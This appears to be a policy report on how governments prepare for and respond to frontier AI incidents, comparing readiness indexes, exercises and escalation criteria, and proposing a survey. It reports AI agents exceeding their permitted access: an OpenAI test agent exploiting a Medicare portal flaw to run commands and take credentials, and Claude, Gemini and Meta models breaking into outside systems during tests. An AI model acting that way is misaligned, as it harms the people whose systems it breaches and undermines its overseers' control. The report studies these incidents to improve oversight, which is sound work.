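The *Global Index for AI Safety* treats recorded incidents as a sign of exposure to risk. Its figures come from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news reports. If a newspaper wrote about the insurer's agent, the case could lower the affected country's score. The same case could raise that country's reporting grade under the World Internet Conference's rules once an authority published a record of it. Zeng led both the index and the World Internet Conference project.

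The two measures cover different things, and a country can be both more exposed and better practised. But exposure is hard to measure from news reports. The monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in the first ten months of 2024, nearly 22 times as many. AI probably caused more harm in 2024, since many more people were using it, but journalists were also paying it much more attention. A country with a large AI industry and a free press will score badly on this measure even if its officials respond well.

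The index covers some preparation indirectly. It includes scores from the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, which covers national response teams. It also scores countries on laws and technical frameworks for AI safety, and 17 of the 40 countries had at least one. Most of the laws were about cybersecurity and information security. Another part scores strategies for preventing catastrophes that threaten human survival. None of the 40 governments had such a strategy. In the outside ratings that the index used for companies, Anthropic scored highest, with a D+.

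*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader set of 43 indicators for 40 countries and again treats incidents as risk exposure. High-income countries averaged 58 on governance instruments such as laws and strategies, compared with 38 for the others. But on the governance environment, which includes incidents, the poorer group scored slightly higher, at 72 to 71. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to lower exposure to AI risks. A country may have few recorded incidents because it uses little AI, in which case its officials get no practice for incidents that come from outside, such as an AI agent run from abroad breaking into a ministry's database.

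The AGILE Index also shows how quickly a legal change can affect a country's rank. China replaced the United States in first place in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a looser approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order. This policy change doesn't necessarily mean that American officials had become worse at dealing with an incident.

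Missing data are another difficulty. Zeng and colleagues fill gaps with estimates based on a country's past results and on how its other indicators usually move together. This may be reasonable for research output, which changes gradually. It would be a poor way to find out whether a country has a reporting channel, because the estimate would mostly reflect similar countries' results.

### Evidence that governments carry out their rules

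The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to separating rules from practice. The Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa published the second edition in July 2026. Financial Nigeria reports an average score of 35 out of 100, with evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases. The share was 45 percent in the poorer countries that the index groups as the Global South. A survey that recorded only whether measures existed would also have counted those without evidence of implementation.

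Much of the recent growth has been in non-binding frameworks. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the average number of topics that frameworks cover in Global South countries rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions, an increase of 88 percent. In the Global North it rose from 8.2 to 11.1, or 35 percent. Financial Nigeria misreports the 88 percent increase as a level, writing that responsible AI content in the Global South "rose to 88%". In the Global South, 78 percent of frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

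The index also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. Such evidence is useful because a government is unlikely to report its own misuse through a channel it runs. Only 18 percent of countries require the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. In the rest, an outside investigator might not know that an agency was using AI when something went wrong.

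The main findings that Financial Nigeria reports do not include how many countries require AI incidents to be reported or have a plan for responding to them. The EU-Africa Chamber notes that AI safety and security is among the fastest-growing areas of governance, but that much of this work consists of technical safeguards. Only 49 countries had frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, so people harmed in these ways may have no obvious place to seek help.

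The two editions also describe different periods. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) reports that, for the first edition, researchers in 138 countries collected evidence on 19 subjects from November 2021 to November 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, when few governments were thinking about AI agents that break into computers.

### Readiness to use AI

Earlier editions of the Government AI Readiness Index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Iida and colleagues broadened the 2025 edition to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. They use 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

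The resilience pillar is the most relevant to incidents. It covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of wider AI use, including whether it monitors and prepares for new risks to safety and security. Because this is much broader than emergency response, a country could score well by planning for changes in employment, even if it had not named a contact for AI system failures.

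The overall score can hide how a country does on resilience. Jamaica came 99th overall but 52nd for resilience. The United States came first overall, which Iida and colleagues credit to its private sector, research institutions and computing infrastructure. These could help in an emergency, since companies and universities employ many of the people who understand the models, but they don't give an official the authority to stop a model.

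A country's rank also depends on how much information researchers can get and what they ask. China rose from 23rd to 8th, and Iida and colleagues think it should probably be even higher, because outsiders have limited information about its government's work. Spain rose from 31st to 13th. Both countries were active in AI policy, but the index had also changed its central question and method, so these jumps don't reliably show how much either country improved.

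A country can rank very differently in indexes with similar names. Spain was 25th of 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, so at least twelve of the countries above it must have ranked below it in the Oxford Insights index. Some of the difference is due to timing, because Spain launched an AI regulator in 2025, after the safety index came out. Most of it probably comes from what the indexes measure. Neither rank is much help in judging whether Spain could handle an AI incident.

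### When governments answer the questions

UNESCO developed its readiness assessment to help countries apply its recommendation on AI ethics. Countries answer the questions with both figures and descriptions. The UN Innovation Network's *Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM)* lists five parts: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological and infrastructural. National teams usually work with local consultants and hold workshops with companies, academics and civil society. These teams can find things that a foreign coder would miss, such as an unpublished procedure or an unstaffed contact point.

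A government may not want to publicise such a weakness. In the Netherlands, two ministries commissioned the research organisation TNO to do the assessment, which puts some distance between the government and the answers. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* calls the resulting report comprehensive and objective, but TNO is describing its own work, so this is weak evidence of quality. For years, governments rated their own health security much higher than outside evaluators did, especially on emergency response, and nothing suggests that AI ministries would rate themselves less generously.

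Governments also supply the answers for the AI part of the OECD's Digital Government Index. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* explains that this part measures how well central governments are prepared to use AI "strategically and responsibly". It covers safeguards such as oversight bodies and transparency about algorithms, but it assesses governments as users of AI. The 2025 edition has no data for Germany or for the United States, where several of the leading frontier developers are based.

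These assessments suit their purpose, since a health ministry that wants to introduce AI needs trained staff, good data and sensible purchasing rules. They become misleading when someone quotes a high score as evidence that the country is safe. Wider use of AI in hospitals and welfare offices creates more places where an incident can happen, so a country can become less prepared for incidents even as it becomes readier to use AI.

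### A metric that asks about emergencies

One self-assessment does ask directly about incidents. GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) comes from the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which consulted more than 200 experts and tried the metric in three countries. Five of its 59 indicators cover preventing, detecting and responding to incidents. They ask whether:

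- national incident response plans include AI risks
- the systems for handling incidents have the resources and up-to-date capabilities they need
- officials have considered how AI tools could help
- crisis planning takes account of AI risks and coordinates the main organisations involved
- sectors share information and learn from one another

The question about resources is especially good because a country can't answer it by citing a strategy. But it requires judgment, so two assessors could easily disagree. The question about AI tools is much weaker, since a single meeting might be enough to show that officials had "considered" them.

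The metric focuses on cybersecurity, which limits the incidents it covers. The insurer's agent fits easily because it exploited a software flaw and copied personal data. The hospital chatbot that recommends dangerous doses after an update fits less well. The metric includes some wider AI risks, but its examples are disinformation, deepfakes and large-scale misuse of data. A country could meet all five indicators with a plan for its cyber team, even if its health regulator had no plan.

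GCSCC designed the metric for countries to assess themselves, so it produces no ranking and its results are hard to compare between countries. None of the 59 indicators covers whether officials have rehearsed the plan.

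## Emergency plans, exercises and real AI incidents

Reporting an AI incident doesn't stop it. After the travel insurer has told country B about its agent, someone still has to decide how serious the break-in is and get the agent switched off. For that, officials need at least five things:

- an agreed threshold for treating an incident as an emergency
- a lead agency
- the power to order a halt, or a company that has agreed to stop when asked
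- contacts abroad who will answer at night
- practice

A country can have a strict reporting law and still lack all five. If it had all five but no reporting law, its officials would respond well, but only to the incidents they happened to hear about.

### Plans that name AI

In February 2026, an article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, called China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis (*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*). China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines add severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. Chinese officials have a written scale to start from, but the article cites no exercise or real incident in which anyone has used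 it.

In its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, the Australian government promised to deal with AI incidents under its existing crisis management framework, which gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a plan. The framework did not list AI as a hazard. The closest listed hazard was a cyber incident, defined as an event affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data.

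The Strategist argues that this definition would fail in some of the worst cases, such as a chatbot coaching someone through making a biological weapon, because nobody would have breached a computer. Ministers might then disagree about who was in charge, and they would call in cybersecurity specialists but no AI developers or data centre operators. The article recommends a separate AI plan that settles in advance who can authorise each measure, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking computing providers to help.

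Whether China was the only country with a plan depends on what counts as one. By the end of August 2026, ten of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had reached the top two tiers for emergency response, which require an emergency plan that covers AI. Some governments may have written such plans since February, but more probably the assessors accepted documents that The Strategist would not have counted, such as a cyber plan with a paragraph on AI. China's own plan is a general emergency plan that lists AI among other hazards, so it may differ from the others only in its level of detail. The claim is plausible if it means a national plan backed by AI-specific severity levels and procedures, but it is a poor guide to how many countries mention AI in their emergency plans today.

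### Three exercises in Europe

In a table-top exercise, participants talk through a fictional emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet.

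In the crisis, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Officials had been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they had no control over people running the new model on their own computers.

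The officials had not agreed when a wave of AI-enabled attacks would become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They couldn't test the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Nobody had assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was to such attacks, so the officials couldn't tell which systems to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

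Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. A government can write down a threshold before a crisis, and if it funds a developer or buys its products, it can demand information as a condition of the funding or purchase. Participants also found that specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning or silence. The shortage of people who can evaluate a frontier model will take much longer to fix.

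Three sessions with one scenario are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the designers made the choices harder by giving the state a stake in the company. But a survey of laws would credit all three countries with a binding duty to report serious incidents, because the EU's AI Act applies in each, and that duty did not give their officials a threshold for declaring a crisis.

### Criteria for raising the alarm

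The eight escalation criteria discussed earlier are one attempt to settle such debates in advance, although they concern international rather than national responses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) arranges them as a series of checks. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. If the incident is on the short list of events that always require a report, such as a developer's loss of control, the assessor escalates at once.

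For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same cause, groups them and scores the harm on a scale that runs up to 5. A score of 4 or 5 leads to escalation if containing the incident requires countries to work together. A less harmful incident can still lead to an alert, for example if it has exposed a weakness that other systems share. In one test case, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was low, but criminals could have done far more with the same access, so the result was an alert.

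The scoring is the weakest part of the method. The researchers' assessments of the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok and the signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users both led to escalation once individual cases were grouped. Yet neither incident scored 4 in any category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the method has no rule for combining scores, so two assessors could easily reach different results.

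Gomez and colleagues cite European financial regulation as an example of thresholds that are easier to apply. These include whether an incident has affected more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasted more than 24 hours, reached at least two member states or cost more than €100,000. An official can check most of these within a day, which would have helped the participants in RAND's exercises.

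For ongoing harms, the paper proposes setting a normal level and reacting to unusual changes, because a threshold for single events doesn't suit them. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A regulator could take that as the baseline and require a report if the share rose above, say, 0.1 percent. For this to work across companies, they would all have to measure the same thing, which they don't do at present.

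### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The question was one of many that the company used for training and testing. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

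Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, places the breach between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had struggled to find the answer it was looking for. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It ran commands, read internal files and wrote files to the server.

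OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Its models also used three other Australian government data services in the same period. They queried a Victorian health system with an exposed access key and obtained technical logs from a crime statistics service in New South Wales. The material they took from a federal health institute appears to have been public already.

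The Prime Minister's office heard about the Medicare breach three months after it happened. The delay had three parts:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 |

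More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company found out only because another incident at the AI platform Hugging Face in July led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own.

OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During this period, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it, although others in the company had.

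The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, in an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and missed the message that day. They found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, began checking its claim of a flaw on Monday, and had confirmed the flaw by Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until about Saturday.

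Services Australia was slow, but its staff handled the matter as a "security vulnerability", which is how OpenAI had described it. The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials, the passwords or keys that open other parts of a system. According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to them, but the company's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email could have left those credentials in use for more than two weeks.

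### Which duties applied

Australian law does not appear to have required OpenAI to tell anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies told the inquiry in October that they could choose whether to notify the authorities. Kwon said that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" and that a law could provide one.

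Australia has deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) refers to new laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, describes a narrower duty under the Cyber Security Act 2024, which requires larger businesses and some operators of critical infrastructure to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. Nobody paid a ransom in this case. Duties of this kind are also meant for the organisation under attack, but OpenAI was responsible for the attacker.

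Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia, but a ban on hacking doesn't require the hacker to report the break-in. Whether OpenAI committed an offence is unresolved. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation is little evidence of whether a crime occurred. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

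The survey by Schwab and colleagues closed on 30 July, about six weeks after the breach and six weeks before the email. It had correctly identified the legal gap in Australia, where none of the 45 provisions obliged a company to report an incident. Someone who looked only at the total would have expected the country to be well prepared.

A survey of laws would not have found that staff checked the inbox once a day. Government auditors have come closer to finding this kind of problem. *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (GovTech Review, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". ANAO also noted that 82 percent of federal bodies of one main type said they had an incident response plan, so a questionnaire asking whether agencies had plans would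 have produced a reassuring result.

### What would have made a difference

If Australia had required developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it arrived on 10 September. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 of the 92 days. The last nine days would also have remained unless the law had named a recipient that was on duty at night and knew whom to call.

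Written escalation criteria might not have produced a clear answer either. Under the gates Gomez and colleagues propose, a developer's loss of control triggers immediate escalation. OpenAI's model took actions the company hadn't authorised, and nobody noticed for weeks, which sounds like a loss of control. But there is no evidence that the model kept its access to the server or resisted being stopped, so an assessor could also decide that this gate didn't apply, score the harm as low and issue only an alert.

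The breach partly supports The Strategist's warning about treating AI incidents as cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute, which might have helped to explain the agent's behaviour, was among the last to hear. But the incident fitted the cyber definition well, since an intruder had read non-public files, and the message moved slowly up through the government for more ordinary reasons.

In April, the Australian Government (2026) described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, but it changed its position in November, when it accepted the 18 recommendations of an urgent review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) details three of them. Recommendation 3 is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is to explore legal protection for developers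 that disclose incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal law reform, including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not yet said how quickly companies would have to report, and it has not published the review. Marles said the review found Australia's cyber agencies to be among the best in the world, but outsiders can't check that against the nine days.

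OpenAI has changed its practice without waiting for a law. It has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that when OpenAI found another breach, affecting New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but at the time the company was under intense public criticism and awaiting clearance for a data centre in Australia.

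### How much one case can prove

A single failure is weak evidence of how often a system fails. A government contact point that works nine times out of ten still has a 10 percent chance of failing the first time it matters. One email is not enough to rank Australia against other countries, especially since most of them have never received such a message.

The tabled documents show that staff checked the inbox once a day and that the first message went to technical staff, who treated it as a software flaw. Those arrangements would have delayed the next warning too, so this one case is good evidence of how Australia's system could fail. A successful response would have been harder to interpret, because it could have depended on one alert employee.

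The breach also tested only part of Australia's readiness, because the agent had finished its work months before anyone in the government heard of it. Nobody had to find a person at OpenAI who could shut the agent down, or decide whether to take a hospital system offline while the agent was still running. Neither the breach nor any legal survey provides much evidence of whether Australia would do better or worse at those tasks.

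Counts of known incidents need similar caution. OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches by reviewing its records. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government systems. A developer that had never checked its records would also have nothing to disclose, so it would appear as safe as Anthropic.

### Escapes from tests and the European response

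Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Google acknowledged that Gemini had accessed three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. Gemini guessed login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Meta has also disclosed an intrusion by a model it was evaluating. Four leading developers have failed to contain a model during training or testing, which is better evidence of a general problem than the Medicare breach alone.

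European officials learned of some of these incidents much sooner than Australian officials learned of theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission before their July disclosures, according to officials cited in The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice and already dealt with its AI Office, so they knew whom to contact. This probably helped, but the cases differ in other ways. Both companies were about to publish, which gave them an obvious reason to tell the regulator before it learned of the incidents from the news.

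The Commission's formal response has been slower. In October it asked both companies for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

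The companies' best defence may be the argument described earlier, that the AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover a model still in testing. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

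The official's reading makes intuitive sense, because an attack on another company's live systems is hard to describe as research. It fits the text less well, since a model that escapes has not been placed on the market in any ordinary sense. It would also make the developer's duties depend on the test's outcome. A company has to assess the risks and secure the test environment before the test starts, but on this reading the Act would not yet apply to the model at that point. The prospect of a fine after an escape might still make companies more careful.

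People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could also argue that the incidents amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would deal with the timing problem, but it would apply the Act to internal research, which the companies say is exempt. A court may eventually have to decide. Before then, the Commission has to establish whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. It asked both companies about this in October.

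## Whether a dedicated survey would reveal gaps, and how to build one

The case for a new survey of readiness for frontier AI incidents rests on four premises:

1. National rules and plans affect how well countries handle incidents.
2. Outsiders can see when a country lacks them.
3. A country that lacks them on paper will usually respond worse.
4. A new survey would show something that existing ones don't.

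All four are partly true. How far each one holds largely determines what a survey should ask, and whether anyone should pay for it.

### Whether rules and plans make a difference

The most direct evidence comes from the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where officials lost time because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials also had to discuss, during the crisis, whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. A government can set the threshold and decide how widely to share intelligence before a crisis begins.

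Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) reaches a similar view from case studies of past crises, which suggest that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. This evidence is indirect because the cases concern international rules that follow a crisis, not the work of stopping one.

However, having a national emergency plan did little to predict COVID-19 deaths once researchers adjusted for income. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give an example of a plan's limits in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain hadn't prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The first premise is therefore most plausible for arrangements that help in many emergencies, such as a duty officer with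 the authority to act, and least plausible for a detailed plan for one predicted emergency.

Only a few countries host frontier developers, which is a good reason not to count countries equally when the question is who controls developers. But other countries' rules still matter because incidents happen there too, as Australia found with its Medicare portal. In late November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the government was treating a cyberattack on its benefits ministry as AI-enabled, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Investigators have not established who was responsible. Burnham also said that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

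A survey should ask different things of different countries. Every country needs someone who can receive a warning and protect public systems. Only some countries can give orders to a developer or, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, cut off computing power in their territory.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can look up a statute, though searches miss some. Emergency plans are harder to find because governments keep many of them secret. A survey that recorded "no plan" whenever a government hadn't published one would often be wrong.

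Some arrangements, however, can't work in secret, because companies need to know what they must report and foreign regulators need to know whom to contact. If a survey finds neither a public reporting duty nor a contact that foreigners can find, a secret plan doesn't make up for their absence. For other arrangements, an agency can confirm that a plan exists, who keeps it and when officials last practised it, without disclosing the plan. The published result should then make clear that it relies on the agency's word.

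Publishing gaps could also help attackers. Mengesha and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this risk, partly because an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. That argument is convincing for a missing law, since laws are public, but less so for the hours when nobody answers an emergency line. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a software flaw before they publish it. A survey could likewise give a government time, perhaps 90 days, to fix an emergency contact that failed to respond before publishing the failure.

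### When a gap on paper matters

A country without an AI emergency law may have a general one that works well enough. China's four-phase response to AI incidents, for example, follows the pattern of its general Emergency Response Law, which officials had already used for natural disasters, serious accidents and outbreaks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that much of the technical work remains to be done. A survey coder who searched only for AI statutes would miss the legal basis of the Chinese system, but the general law did not supply the details needed for AI incidents.

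Britain's general emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and the UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a coming review of it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants additional powers to deal with AI emergencies. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the think tank's proposals, lists powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models during a crisis.

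The fairest approach is to count a general law whenever officials can cite the power they would use and that power reaches the company concerned. The second condition will often be harder to meet, because the company able to stop an AI agent may be abroad. A new AI law would not necessarily reach that company either.

Companies may also report incidents when the law doesn't require it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the European Commission. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it is unclear how they use the agreement. Arrangements like this help only as long as companies want to cooperate.

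The third premise is therefore the weakest of the four. A missing law is a good reason to examine a country more closely, but it doesn't show that its response to an AI incident would fail.

### What existing surveys leave out

The World Internet Conference already asks whether countries have AI emergency plans, cover near misses and hold exercises. It also has an indicator on controlling how AI is deployed, and only five of its 24 countries reached the top two tiers, which require a record that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system. This comes close to covering who can order a halt, but a country could meet the requirement because its regulator restricted a chatbot after a six-month investigation, which would be little evidence that the regulator could act at short notice outside working hours.

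Other sources cover more countries in less detail. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator profiles 89 states, but Schwab and colleagues note that inventories of this type often list policies without recording what duties they impose or on whom.

The World Internet Conference and Schwab and colleagues together examined 30 countries and territories, as well as the EU, whose rules also apply in 24 member states that they did not examine individually. Neither survey covered the other 140 or so members of the United Nations, most of which are smaller or poorer. Even a basic survey of those countries' laws would provide new information, while another survey of the 30 would mostly repeat what researchers already know, apart from recent changes.

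Any survey can become outdated as laws and policies change. Schwab and colleagues expect this to happen to their findings within months. South Africa, for example, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and Australia has promised legislation since their survey closed. A new survey should therefore date every answer and recheck a country after it passes a law or suffers a serious incident. Some answers remain useful as they age. If officials last tested a contact in 2024, for instance, the old date is a sign that the contact may no longer work.

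A survey that tested named contacts and powers would probably find specific, fixable gaps that existing surveys miss. It would not reliably predict which countries will cope best with AI incidents. A survey of legal texts alone would be worth doing mainly where nobody has done one.

### The closest existing proposal

Mengesha and colleagues come closest to proposing such a survey. They start from the capabilities a government would need in a crisis instead of the laws it has. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model or containing its deployment. For a given scenario, raters decide whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others.

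The full design has 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations for each rater. The pilot covered only 13 capabilities, and the research team rated each combination itself, at most twice. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. In some scenarios where developers lose control of a model, the response depended on 12 of the 13 at once.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". That seems too strong, because a country that can detect an attack but can't stop it can still warn its hospitals. But the pilot illustrates why averaging across capabilities could mislead, and they sensibly avoid a combined score.

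The method identifies what governments need but does not assess what any particular government has. Mengesha and colleagues call comparative audits of jurisdictions "the natural next step". The design below is one way to do this at a much smaller scale, with three scenarios and six questions about each.

### Legal texts and named agencies

The legal part should code any law that would apply to an incident, including general laws on computer crime, data protection and emergencies. Coders would record the four elements of a reporting duty, whether the duty covers near misses, who has the power to order a halt, and which companies that power covers. Where researchers have already collected this information, the team should check and update it.

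The second part is a questionnaire. Organisers should send it to named offices, because "the government" has no phone number and ministries may disagree. In most countries the list would include the cyber response team, the AI regulator or institute, the emergency management office and perhaps the health and financial regulators. Each office would answer separately:

- Which phone number or inbox receives reports of AI incidents, and during which hours does someone monitor it?
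- Which office leads if an AI system breaks into a public database? What if a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice?
- Who can sign an order to stop an AI system, and who can sign it if that person is away?
- Which foreign authorities and AI developers could the office reach tonight?
- When did someone last test each contact, and what record is there of the test?

Disagreement between the answers is one of the most useful things the questionnaire could reveal. If the cyber team and the AI regulator each name the other as the lead, the survey has revealed a problem before an incident occurs.

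Developers should get a shorter version of the survey. The Future of Life Institute already asks AI companies about incident response for its own index. For a readiness survey, researchers could ask each leading developer whom it would call in a given country and compare the answer with the contact that the country's agencies named. In Australia, OpenAI wrote to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and this comparison might have revealed the problem beforehand.

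### Three scenarios

Scenarios test what happens when officials have to use their laws and contacts. Organisers would give officials a short, incomplete account of an incident and ask them to respond using only the documents and phone numbers they would have on a weekend. The officials would actually make the calls and tell whoever answers that this is a test.

In the first scenario, an AI agent run by a company in one country breaks into a public system in another, as the travel insurer's agent did. In the second, someone steals the weights of a frontier model and runs a copy on rented computers abroad. In the third, the near miss discussed earlier, a model under test reaches its developer's internal network.

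The table shows the six questions and what a good answer would cover.

| Question | Agent breaches a foreign public system | Stolen model weights | Near miss inside a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told? | The breached agency, its cyber team and the regulator in the agent's home country | The developer's regulator, and countries where the copy may be running | The developer's regulator, and anyone whose systems were at risk |
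| By whom? | The company running the agent, or the developer if it notices first | The developer | The developer, or an employee if the company stays silent |
| By when? | Within hours, because the agent may still be running | Within hours, before the thief makes more copies | Within days |
| Under what law? | An AI, cybersecurity or data-breach law | An AI or security law | An AI law that covers near misses, or a voluntary scheme |
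| Who can order a halt? | An authority with power over the company or the developer | An authority with power over the data centre | An authority that can stop the developer's tests |
| When was the contact last tested? | Date of the last call to the foreign regulator | Date of the last call to the data centre | Date of the last test of the reporting line |

"No law requires it" is an acceptable answer to the fourth question, and an important finding. The fifth question needs the most care. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a government agency coordinate "an emergency containment" and then investigate the cause. Officials should explain who could order a containment now, what the order would require and what would happen if the company ignored it. They should also consider asking a developer to stop voluntarily, which may be quicker than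 an order.

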